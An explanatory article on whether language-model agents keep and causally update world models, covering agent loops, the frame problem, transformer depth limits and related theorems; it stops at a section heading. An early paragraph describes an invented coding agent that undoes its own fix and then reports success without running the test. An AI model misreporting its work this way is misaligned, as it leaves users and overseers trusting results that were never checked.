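# World models and causal state updates in language-model agents

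## What it means for an agent to have a world model and to update it

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it reads a record of what has happened so far, writes the next action, and receives the result. Researchers disagree about whether such agents have a working model of their surroundings that they revise as events come in. Some think training has given them one, while others think they choose each action from a fresh reading of the text, with no running account of what changed and why. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is badly suited to keeping a running state and compensates by looking back over its whole input. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) instead attributes the problem to training, arguing that predicting the next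 piece of text does not force a model to stay consistent with the process that produced the text, so any resemblance to a world model will be narrow and fragile.

In older AI, programmers wrote the world model by hand, so people rarely had to ask whether a system had one. Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, gives the example of the chess program that Alan Turing wrote in 1949, which centred on a model of the game that it updated after every move. Programmers don't write a world model into a language model. Any world model it has comes from training, so researchers have to investigate whether one exists.

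*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) gives an invented example of a coding agent that goes wrong through steps that could each seem reasonable on their own. The agent decides that an expiry check should use `<=` instead of `<`, and edits the file. When a different test failure appears, it edits the file again, overwriting part of its first edit and restoring the original `<`. It then reports success without running the test.

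### One step of the loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes such a loop for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A program assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model then produces more tokens, which form either a message for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists files. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt without changing the earlier text, and queries the model again. Each pass through this loop is a step, and a long task may take hundreds of steps. The text that the model can read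 at any moment is its context.

Inside the model, each token first becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors that the layer below produced for that token and for the ones before it. These vectors are the network's hidden states. From the top vector at the last token the network computes a probability for every possible next token; the program picks one, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. (Servers usually store part of what the layers computed for earlier tokens, the so-called keys and values, to avoid computing it twice.)

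Codex sends the entire record with every request, so the server needs no memory of the last step to compute the next. Bolin calls such requests "fully stateless". Anything the agent carries forward must therefore be in that record or be computed from it. Systems differ in whether they keep the model's earlier reasoning in the text. Codex puts it back into the prompt in encrypted form, while the default chat formats of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, two families of open models from Alibaba, remove it, as Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) point out in *Computation, Not Memory*.

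The record also cannot grow indefinitely, because a model can read only so many tokens at once. When a run nears the limit, the program replaces the record with something shorter. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has the model summarise its history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. Some agents also write notes to files and read them back later. Anthropic describes one that kept tallies this way over thousands of steps while playing Pokémon.

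### Three meanings of "world model"

World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the phrase to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. The phrase is now used so widely that a survey, *World Models* (2026), found no universally accepted definition. A small example, in which Ana does three things to three boxes, helps to distinguish the main meanings.

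| Event | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | empty | coin | key |
| 1. Ana puts a ring in A | ring | coin | key |
| 2. Ana moves the ring from A to B | empty | coin, ring | key |
| 3. Ana removes the coin from B | empty | ring | key |

A world model can be a representation of how things stand now. After event 2, something in the system corresponds to "B holds a coin and a ring". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, reserve the term for this and give it an exact definition, with a robot vacuum cleaner as the example. A camera turns the living room into images, and a network turns the images into motor commands. Somewhere in between there may be hidden states from which a simple function can read the robot's position on a floor plan. Write w for the actual room, α for the camera, f₁ for the network up to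 those hidden states, g for the simple readout, and φ for the simplification that turns a room into a position on a plan. The network contains a world model if

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))),

that is, if reading the plan off the network gives the same answer as measuring it in the room. Both φ and g have to be simple, because a sufficiently elaborate g could extract almost anything. In practice g is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from the hidden states. For the model to count as learned, the same kind of readout must also fail on the raw input; otherwise the data already contained the map and the network added nothing. That requirement excludes more than one might expect. Elan Barenholtz recovered the coordinates of cities and the birth years of historical figures from simple word vectors of the kind that predate language models, with R² values (the share of variation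 explained) of 0.71 to 0.87, according to MPCR Lab's *New Paper: World Properties without World Models*.

In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward, a world model is usually a predictor of what an action will do. If B holds a coin and a ring and someone takes out the coin, the model predicts "B holds a ring". *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies this idea to text. It trains a language model to predict what an environment, such as a computer terminal or a search engine, will return next, given the history and the agent's latest action. Learning to predict these observations does not settle whether the model contains any readable representation of the terminal's state.

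The most demanding meaning is a causal model, which represents what causes what and can therefore also answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals. Kori and Russo (2026) object in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that one label covers all of these meanings although they involve different commitments. Upreti and colleagues review the components that an agent's world model would need and describe the causal component as "largely absent" from current agents, though they base this on their reading of the literature, not on measurement.

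Some parts of a world model can exist without the others. Li and colleagues imagine a program that perfectly predicts every next tic-tac-toe board from a lookup table of move sequences, and they see little use in saying that it has a model of the game. Conversely, a floor plan with a vacuum cleaner marked on it shows where the machine is, but not what will happen when it hits a chair.

### Observing, intervening and supposing otherwise

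A good predictor can also lack a causal model, and this matters for agents. Suppose Ana always peeks into box B and reaches in only when she sees something there. A log records her reaching but not her peeking. Every reach into B in the log brings out an object, so a predictor trained on the log will forecast an object for any reach into B. The forecast is correct as long as Ana does the reaching, but an agent that reaches in without looking may find the box empty.

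Seeing someone reach into box B is evidence that the box held something. When the agent itself reaches in, that is an intervention, written do(reach), and it doesn't change what the box holds. According to Kori and Russo, this difference disappears if nothing unrecorded influences both the action and its outcome, as when someone picks the actions at random. Otherwise, a forecast conditioned on an action still predicts what follows when that action is observed, but the agent can't use it to determine what its own action would cause.

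A counterfactual describes what would have happened if one thing in the past had been different. If Ana had never put the ring in A, she could not have moved it to B, so event 2 would not have happened either. Removing the coin did not depend on the ring, so that would still have happened. B would end up empty, and C would still hold the key. An agent can't work this out from the last row of the table alone, because it also needs the starting point, the events, and knowledge of which events depended on which.

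### The state update and the belief state

Mozer and colleagues write the updating of a state as

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t),

where x_t is the latest event, s_{t−1} the state before it, s_t the state after it, and f the rule that leads from one to the other. Each row of the table follows in this way from the row above and the event beside it, with no need to consult anything earlier.

How much the old state matters depends on the event. An agent can use "Ana puts a ring in A" without knowing what A held before. Mouseli and Moayedi built a small file system in which the agent does need the old state. Messages report that a background job has toggled the lock on a file but don't give the new setting, so an agent that has lost the old setting can't work out the new one from the message. Notes do not remove the problem, because a note records the state at the time of writing. In 75 test cases, an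 earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked and a later toggle locked it. Qwen3-8B, acting without writing out any reasoning first, moved the locked file in 31 of these cases when the notes were in its context and in 10 when they were not. Qwen3.5-9B, with the notes, moved it in 17.

Often an agent cannot see the state. Suppose Ana reports only that she took the ring out of A and put it in one of the other boxes. The agent's best summary is then "the ring is in B or in C", perhaps with a probability for each. A compact summary of everything the history implies about what the agent cannot see is called a belief state. If somebody opens C and finds only the key, the belief state changes even though the contents of the boxes do not. How detailed a belief state must be depends on the questions the agent has to answer with it. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of predicting whether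 a drawer will open. The agent can ignore the drawer's texture but must remember that it may be latched.

### What an update has to leave alone

None of Ana's actions involves box C, so whoever filled in the table had to copy that box's entry, the key, from each row to the next. Having to specify what each action leaves unchanged is the frame problem. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) encountered it in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* when they tried to prove in formal logic that one person could reach another by telephone. To complete the proof, they had to add an assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Every action seemed to need such a clause for every fact it does not affect. With n actions and m changeable facts, that can require mn conditions. Three kinds of action and three boxes need at most nine, but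 fifty commands and ten thousand files could need half a million.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an even simpler example. A logic program has one rule that painting an object sets its colour and another that moving it sets its position. If someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, the program can conclude that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because the rules don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

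One remedy McCarthy and Hayes proposed was to list only what an action changes and presume the rest unchanged. McCarthy later stated this presumption in *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985): "Generally, things remain as they were". Exceptions complicate the rule. In the Encyclopedia's example, a robot instructed to take a cup out of a cupboard also moves a spoon resting in the cup. If the robot updates only its record of the cup, its record of the spoon's location will be wrong. Logicians have more or less solved the technical problem, but philosophers still argue about how a system could tell, in an open-ended world, which of its beliefs an event bears on.

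A language model has no hand-written list of what actions leave unchanged, so it has to learn this in training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tracked ChatGPT's predictions through sequences of described steps. As the steps went on, the model increasingly replaced correct facts with wrong ones, even though the step had not affected them. Its correct updates also became rarer, but the drop in correct facts that it left unchanged was much steeper.

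A causal state update makes the changes an event causes, leaves everything else as it was, and respects which events depend on which. The third requirement does not follow from the first two, because a system can get each local transition right and still put the events in the wrong causal order (*World Agent*, 2026).

### Two ways to the same answer

Suppose Bea and Carl hear Ana's actions read aloud. Bea updates her table after each action. Carl only lists the actions, under a note of what the boxes held at the start. When someone asks what is in box B, Bea reads the last row of her table. Carl starts with the coin that was in B, goes through his list for actions involving B, adds the ring at event 2 and removes the coin at event 3. Both answer "a ring", so their answers alone don't show who tracked the contents throughout and who worked them out only when asked.

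Bea tracks the state incrementally. Carl waits until a question arises, then works out the state of only the box in question by applying a single function to the initial state and all the events together, s_t = g(s_0, x_1, …, x_t). Mozer and colleagues distinguish looking back through a record from maintaining a state, and they credit much of the transformer's success to looking back. Carl needs to know what putting, moving and removing do just as much as Bea does, so whether an agent tracks incrementally is a separate question from whether it understands what events bring about.

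Carl's work grows with the length of his list, and he does all of it when the question is asked. He can't answer without the list, whereas Bea could discard hers. But if Bea has kept only her last row, she can't say what B held two events ago, or what it would hold if Ana had left the ring at home. An agent whose record has just been replaced by a summary is in the same position as Bea, however it worked before. It no longer has the events, and any mistake in the summary is now part of its state.

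### What different kinds of evidence can show

Right answers do not distinguish Bea from Carl, so we need other evidence, some of which is mathematical. A theorem can show that any system that performs well enough on a wide enough range of tasks must contain certain information, or that a network of a given depth cannot compute certain updates once the list of events is long. Such results hold for every system that meets their assumptions, but whether a particular agent meets them is an empirical question.

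Measurements inside a network give more direct evidence about the two methods. A researcher can train a probe on the hidden states just after event 2, before anyone has asked about B, and see whether they already encode "ring in B". Even if they do, the network may not use that information. To find out, researchers use activation patching. They replace the hidden states with those from another run, in which Ana moved the ring to C, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Both techniques require access to the network's internals, which outsiders seldom have for the strongest models.

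Behavioural tests need no such access. In the standard design, as Upreti and colleagues describe it, you change one thing in a task, hold the rest fixed, and compare the answers. Adding an event that affects only box A should not change the answer about C. A memorised table is useless for a longer list or an arrangement of boxes that cannot have occurred in training. These tests are good at finding where a system fails, but they are weaker at showing how it works when it succeeds, because Bea and Carl may both pass.

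Records of long runs contain failures that nobody thought to test for, at lengths beyond any designed test. But the causes of these failures are hard to separate. When an agent undoes its own edit two hundred steps in, the log alone may not show whether the agent had lost track of the file, misread the task, or judged badly.

Finally, researchers can change the agent, for instance by giving it an explicit table to maintain or by training it to predict the results of its actions, and compare it with the unaltered version. If the altered agent does better, the change helped that agent on that task. This does not prove that the original had no internal state, because it may have had one that was unreliable or that did not affect its actions.

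## What a transformer carries from one step to the next

The best-developed argument against a running world model starts from the design of the transformer. Mozer and colleagues, three researchers at Google DeepMind, set it out in April 2026. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Between steps, an agent keeps only text and the vectors that the network has computed from that text.
2. Inside the network, a revised state can appear only in a higher layer than the state it revises.
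3. A network has a fixed number of layers, so a state that changes with every event eventually runs out of them.
4. Looking back over the record doesn't always help, because for some sequences of events no shortcut fits into a fixed number of layers.
5. Therefore a transformer cannot keep a state up to date indefinitely.

Elan Barenholtz, a cognitive scientist at Florida Atlantic University, goes further. The magazine summary of his essay *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality* includes the sentence "An LLM stores no facts, no model of the world." In a recorded conversation, Thoughtforms Life's *discussion 1 with elan barenholtz*, he himself makes the slightly different claim that language "doesn't need a world model". Mozer's group regards the missing state as a defect that engineers should repair, whereas Barenholtz thinks the success of language models shows that brains may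 manage without an inner model too.

The argument from architecture is strong against a model that has to answer without writing anything first, but much weaker against an agent that reasons in writing and can reread its record.

### Text, keys and values

Transformers look back through an operation called attention, which each layer performs. From every token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are themselves vectors. To work out the new vector for the current token t, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far. Close matches get large weights, and the weights add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values,

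output_t = a_{t,1}v_1 + a_{t,2}v_2 + … + a_{t,t}v_t,

where v_i is the value of token i and a_{t,i} is its weight. If the current token belongs to a question about box B, most of the weight may fall on earlier tokens that mention B.

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. Adding text to the end of the record therefore leaves the earlier keys and values unchanged, so a server can store them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this cache can get, using a layer with the dimensions of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. If every attention head in the layer keeps its own keys and values, the layer's cache for a text of about 32,000 tokens holds 268 million numbers, or 512 MiB.

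Deleting the cache only adds computing time, because the network can recompute the same keys and values from the text, apart from small rounding differences. The cache therefore adds no information to the text, which is why the server behind Codex needs no memory of earlier steps.

An agent does keep only text and what the network computes from it, but this doesn't show that the agent has no state to update. Bea's table of boxes adds no information to Ana's actions either, since anyone could rebuild it from the starting contents and the list of actions, yet it is still a state that Bea updates. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) describes a language model's state as "re-derived from context each pass", where a general world model would have a stored variable. That isn't quite right when a cache is in use, because the network doesn't redo its work on earlier tokens. If the vectors at the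 end of event 2 already encode "the ring is in B", the cache preserves the keys and values that later layers computed from them, and later tokens can use them. If the vectors don't encode it, the network has to work out the ring's location when somebody asks. Both are possible with the same cache, so we can't tell from its existence whether a model works like Bea or like Carl.

The agent loses anything that is removed from the text. This matters most for written reasoning, where the model may have worked out the current state in detail. Codex keeps that reasoning in the prompt, but some chat formats, such as Qwen3's, remove it. After removal, the server can no longer use the keys and values computed from the reasoning, and it must recompute those for any text that followed. If the model mentioned only in its reasoning that a file was locked, it has to work that out again from the remaining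 text. The same goes for a number it chose privately in a guessing game.

### Why a revised state climbs the layers

Write h(t, ℓ) for the vector at token t and layer ℓ. A transformer computes it as

h(t, ℓ) = F_ℓ(h(1, ℓ−1), h(2, ℓ−1), …, h(t, ℓ−1)).

Every vector on the right comes from the layer below, so the computation for a token at a given layer can use anything the network computed for earlier tokens at lower layers, but not what it computed for them at the same layer or higher.

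Suppose the network works like Bea and applies each event to the state that the previous one left. Say the vectors for event 1 first encode "A holds the ring" at layer 5. The tokens of event 2 can't use this at layers 1 to 5, so they can encode "the ring has moved to B" at layer 6 at the earliest. Event 3 then needs layer 7. In Llama-2-7B, an older model with 32 layers, the twenty-eighth such event would use the top layer, and the network would have no layer left to compute the result of the twenty-ninth. The top layer does affect later steps, because the program uses it to pick the next token, but a single token carries far less information than the vector that produced it.

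A transformer can fail well before it runs out of layers, because its lower layers cannot use information that only becomes available in higher ones. Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a story in which Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Lepori and colleagues had found that when Gemma2-9B, an open model from 2024, processes the word "bank" in such sentences, its lower layers hold a mixture of the two meanings and only deeper layers settle on the river bank. When a later question asks whether Fred will find a cash machine at the bank, the lower layers process its tokens without access to the settled meaning. The familiar association between banks and cash machines can then determine the answer before the right meaning has any effect.

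Gemini 2.5 Flash made a mistake of this kind in 2025. It first advised on footwear for fishing at a river bank, then said that Fred would very likely find a cash machine there, without noting the change. Mozer's group adds that Gemini sometimes got the dialogue right and that newer models make the error much less often. So the delay is real, but models can evidently learn to work around it, at least in a two-step case like this one.

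Some designs give a network more depth by running the same layers several times. This lets it track more events, but the number is still limited because each event moves the state to a later layer pass. Recurrent layers can avoid this limit by passing a state from one token to the next within the same layer. Some recent open models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, combine recurrent layers with attention, so the argument doesn't apply to them unchanged. According to Merrill and colleagues, however, both leave out a change to the update rule that increases what such layers can compute.

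### Eight swaps in three rounds

A transformer needs at least one layer per event only if it applies the events one at a time, and it often doesn't have to. Suppose Ana lines up a coin, a key, a ring, a stamp and a bead in places 1 to 5, and then swaps the contents of eight pairs of places in this order: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 1 and 4, 3 and 5, 2 and 4, 1 and 3, and 4 and 5.

Bea rewrites the row after every swap. She needs eight operations, and none of them can begin before the previous one has finished. But two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, and one can work out that rearrangement without knowing which object is where. Under the first two swaps, for example, whatever starts in place 1 goes to place 2 and then to place 3. Four people could each combine one pair of swaps at the same time, two could then combine the results, and one could finish:

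| Round | Swaps combined | Where the contents of places 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 end up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 4, 2, 3, 5, 1 |
| 1 | 5 and 6 | 1, 4, 5, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 7 and 8 | 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 3, 4, 2, 5, 1 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 3, 5, 4, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 |

According to the last line, the coin ends up in place 4, the key in 2, the ring in 5, the stamp in 1 and the bead in 3. Bea gets the same row with about the same total amount of work, but this method needs only three successive rounds, which matters because a transformer has limited depth. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so four combinations in one layer take no longer than one.

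Each doubling of the list adds one round, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) that, for a list of length n, depth growing with log n is necessary and sufficient for a broad class of such problems. This class covers the regular languages, which include any process that moves between finitely many states by fixed rules. They also cite Fagnou and colleagues (2024), who proved that a task of tracking entities through n changes requires log n + 1 layers, and whose experiments were consistent with the proof.

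A state usually has parts, which can reduce the depth a network needs. If one group of events affects only box A and another only box C, the network can process the two groups in parallel, and the depth it needs depends on the longest chain of events in which each depends on the one before. An agent may make hundreds of edits in a session, but only a handful affect any one line of code. Many questions about the past also need no state update, because a transformer can look up the earlier information. In the 1990s, researchers tested recurrent networks on the "latch" problem, in which the network has to retain one piece of information from early in a sequence until much later. The problem was hard enough to motivate a new kind of network.

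The pairing method works well for swaps because any combination of them, however long, can be written as five numbers. But a combination of edits to a large file system may be almost as long as the list of edits. For changes like that, combining in pairs saves rounds but makes each round harder.

### The theorem about five objects

A million swaps take only twenty rounds, but the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers in a given network is fixed. A better method might always need only a fixed number of rounds. Whether one exists is a question in circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them.

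The complexity class TC0 consists of the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, whatever the input's length, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. Some of these gates can output the majority value of their inputs. The class NC1 consists of the problems that circuits of simple gates can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and complexity theorists widely believe that some problems in NC1 are not in TC0.

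*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) derives the limit on transformers from two results. Several groups showed that a fixed-depth transformer answering without intermediate text can solve only problems in TC0. Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is NC1-complete, so any problem in NC1 can be rewritten as such a composition. If a fixed-depth transformer could correctly compose every list of these permutations, at every length and without intermediate text, every problem in NC1 would also be in TC0. No such transformer exists if the two classes differ. The proof requires at least five objects because permutations of four or fewer have a simpler algebraic structure.

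Merrill and colleagues conclude that transformers "lack the expressive power to robustly represent state tracking tasks". That is right if a state-tracking task includes lists of any length. For any fixed maximum length, though, a network of modest depth is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a network needs four layers for each round of pairing. With 32 layers it could complete eight rounds, enough to track 256 swaps in a row without writing anything down.

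Agents seldom face this problem. They usually write something or receive a new result between changes, and the changes are seldom arbitrary rearrangements in which every event affects the final position of every object. The theorem rules out a fixed-depth transformer that can track any kind of state over sequences of any length. It doesn't explain why an agent loses track of a file after forty steps, unless the agent was using a method much less efficient than the best one available.

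The log-depth proof shows that suitable weights exist but, as Mozer and colleagues point out, it does not show that training will find them. They list several studies in which networks trained on problems of limited length learned shortcuts of this general kind, and others in which researchers designed training objectives to encourage such shortcuts. Ordinary training on text has no such objective. A network may have enough layers for 256 swaps but handle only ten because its training data rarely required more.

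### Putting the state back into the input

A model can avoid the ceiling by writing out the new row after each swap, in effect keeping Bea's table in the text. The written row enters at the network's first layer on the next step, so the model can use its full depth to apply the next swap. Eight swaps then take eight written lines, each requiring only one update.

Writing intermediate steps changes the formal result. Huang and colleagues summarise earlier proofs that a fixed-depth transformer can solve NC1-complete problems, including the one with five objects, if the number of steps it may write is proportional to the length of the input. If the number of steps may grow as some power of the length, a two-layer transformer can compute anything that polynomial-size circuits can. The state can still run out of layers within the computation of each token, but this no longer limits how long an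 agent can keep a state.

Huang's group also asked whether a transformer would learn this method through training. They proved that a one-layer transformer, trained by gradient descent to follow a chain of operations and write down each intermediate value, learns to do so even for permutations of five objects. When the operations formed a simple cycle, like turning a dial with six positions, a network trained on short chains was almost perfect on much longer ones, but with permutations of five objects it worked only on chains up to a fixed multiple of the training length.

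The difference comes from finding the right line to read. At each step the network has to pick out the latest value and the next operation from its text. On the dial, only one operation leads from a given position to another, and training makes attention concentrate sharply on the correct items. But many permutations move an object from place 3 to place 5, so some wrong items look partly right, and a longer text contains more of them to draw attention away. Training the network repeatedly on its own solutions overcame this, doubling the length it could handle each time. The network was tiny and had no information about word order, so the exact limits don't transfer to language models. But the experiment shows that a network that goes wrong on a long record may still be able to apply an event correctly, and may fail only because it applies the event to an out-of-date line.

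Mozer and colleagues accept that written reasoning gets around the depth limit, but they call it "a cop out" for everyday inferences. It uses up context and computation, and they think it odd that a system should have to keep reminding itself of things people track without effort, such as how two characters in a novel are related. These objections concern efficiency and resemblance to people, and they do not show that an agent which writes down its state lacks one. Writing the state down also lets a person or another program read and correct it. However, the state is available only as long as the text is kept. When a chat format strips out earlier reasoning, it also removes the state that the reasoning put back into the input, leaving the model with only its layers and the rest of the record.

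Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, tried to measure how much written notes help. The agents move through a small grid they cannot see. They have to find a key, use it to open a chest, and leave with the treasure. They learn about the walls only from messages, such as a report that a wall blocks the way. In the harder mazes, rivers carry the agent downstream and pits send it to another pit. The agent's history contains everything it needs to map the parts of the maze it has explored.

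In one version, the model chose each move directly from the history of moves and messages. On five-by-four mazes with rivers and pits, four lighter models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Light, succeeded in at most 3 of 100 attempts, no better than moving at random. GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 30% of attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 40%. In another version, the model first wrote notes on what it had explored and what it planned to do. GPT-5.5 then rose to 60% and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 70%, while the lighter models scored zero.

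Potapov infers that the models had not been building the contents of their notes in their hidden states, even though those contents could be derived from the history. The results are consistent with this, but they rest on only a few runs of the two stronger models. The notes also contained plans, and writing the notes gave the model more computation before every move, so a model that already tracked its position well but planned badly could have improved just as much. The lighter models gained nothing, so evidently a model needs more than somewhere to write the state. It also has to write down the right things and use them.

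### Does an agent need a stored state?

Even if the argument from architecture established that a transformer never keeps a running state, it would take further argument to show that the transformer has no model of the world, or that it does worse for lacking one.

In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, Barenholtz describes how a model generates a token, appends it to the sequence and feeds the whole sequence back in to get the next one. Part of his position is that this process needs only the sequence and the learned relations between words. In his essay on perception, he similarly asks why a brain would build a stand-in for the world instead of using the incoming signal directly, if that signal already contains enough information to reconstruct the world. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks: "the world is its own best model".

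This is partly right for an agent with a complete record. Carl answers correctly without a table, and a coding agent can read the file itself, which is more reliable than any memory of it. A stored state also wouldn't help with changes that the record omits. If somebody else edits the file unobserved, Bea's table and Carl's list both go out of date.

A complete record solves the problem of memory, but Carl still has to compute the current state from the recorded events, and the limits on depth apply to him as they do to Bea. He also has to do this at the right moment. An agent that can check a file will do so only if something prompts it to doubt its assumptions about the file, and noticing that an assumption may be out of date already requires some understanding of what the last few actions changed.

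The claim that language models have no world model at all needs different evidence, and Barenholtz's own research makes a more cautious case than the magazine's summary of him. Earlier studies read facts about the world from a network's hidden states. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) examines how much of this information can be recovered from static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. For 39,585 places around the world, averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave R² values of 0.50 to 0.59 for latitude and longitude. For about 37,500 historical figures, it gave 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Barenholtz obtained much higher values from the hidden states of Llama-2-7B, 0.87 for location and 0.78 for year of death.

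He closed much of the gap by using a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, so that Paris in France and Paris in Texas no longer shared one. For the places and people that had such a vector, R² rose to 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, while Llama-2-7B reached about 0.9 and 0.82. The language model still located places far more precisely, with a typical error of about 760 kilometres, compared with 2,450 for the article vectors. But placing every location at its country's average position would give an R² of 0.96, so a high R² may show little more than that a representation gets the country right. Llama-2-7B ordered places within countries only weakly.

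Barenholtz concludes that reading a fact from hidden states does not by itself distinguish a model of the world from a rich set of word associations. He says he is not claiming that language models necessarily lack a world model. The largest network he tested dates from 2023, and he leaves out experiments that alter hidden states to see whether the output changes.

His test is useful for checking claims about facts that a network learned in training, such as where Paris is, but much less so for claims about a state that changes as the model reads. Dubois argues that sceptics of language models confuse the interface (tokens) with the representation (hidden states), and he cites networks trained on board-game moves whose hidden states encode the current board. Averaging static vectors cannot explain such results, because it discards word order. "Ana moves the ring from A to B" and "Ana moves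 the ring from B to A" have the same average, so a system that reliably tells their outcomes apart must be doing more than averaging.

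## Theorems that capable agents must contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does well enough at a wide range of multi-step tasks must have a world model. The paper uses "world model" to mean a predictor of what actions do, not a representation of how things stand now. From such an agent's choices, an outsider can work out approximately how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The proof puts no condition on how engineers built or trained the agent, so it would apply to a transformer. For agents this capable, it rules out the view of Rodney Brooks, whom Barenholtz quotes, that an agent could behave intelligently by responding to the world directly, without a model of it.

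People often cite an older theorem, published by Conant and Ashby in 1970, as proof that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens's group, the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, such a controller follows a fixed rule, which could be to do the same thing in every state.

### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent sees the current state exactly at every step. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′|s,a). The agent can eventually reach any state from any other.

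The agent receives a goal along with the history and picks an action. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a set of alternative sequences, where completing any one counts as success. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's regret must be bounded, meaning that for every goal of depth n or less, it must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best agent would achieve a goal half the time, this one must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

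Under these conditions the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For small δ and large n, the error shrinks faster, scaling as δ/√n + 1/n. Either way, the estimate improves as the agent succeeds more often or manages longer goals. The guarantee is weak for rare transitions, because a small absolute error can still be many times the transition's probability. An imperfect agent may therefore know nothing about them.

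Agents that care only about the immediate outcome need no such model. To reach a desired state on the next step, an agent has to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent of this kind put no limits on the transition probabilities, because if every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were.

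### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a robot stands at a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure, and can only watch the robot's actions, gives it a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can raise its left arm, then push the closed door ten times and have it open at most r times. Or it can raise its right arm, then push ten times and have the door open more than r times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so the best it can do is first raise the arm that matches the more likely result.

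| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right arm |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right arm |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left arm |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left arm |

The outsider starts with r = 0, raises it by one each time, and notes the value at which the robot first switches to its left arm. The switch comes at r = 7, the median number of openings. Dividing 7 by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.7. The published algorithm subtracts a half from r first, which gives 0.65. Ten tries can't give a much more precise estimate, because the robot would switch at the same r for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74.

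Each try adds two sub-goals and the first move adds one, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. At that depth the theorem guarantees an error of no more than 0.145 for a perfect agent, and lowering that bound to 0.0145 takes a thousand tries. An imperfect agent's switching point can be less exact. With δ = 0.2 the robot would still have to switch at 7, since picking the wrong side at 6 or 7 would reduce its chance of success by more than a fifth. With δ = 0.4 it could wait until 8.

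Goals like these test almost directly whether an agent knows the probability, so the theorem is less surprising than its title suggests. An agent that always picks the right side of a bet must know something about the odds. The proof requires competence at only n such goals for each transition, and Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also suffice. But the theorem would not apply to an agent that was poor at these goals, and such an agent could still be excellent at useful work.

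They tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. Even so, with goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. These agents planned with an explicit model, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not that an agent built without one, such as a language model, acquires one.

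### Agents that are competent only in places

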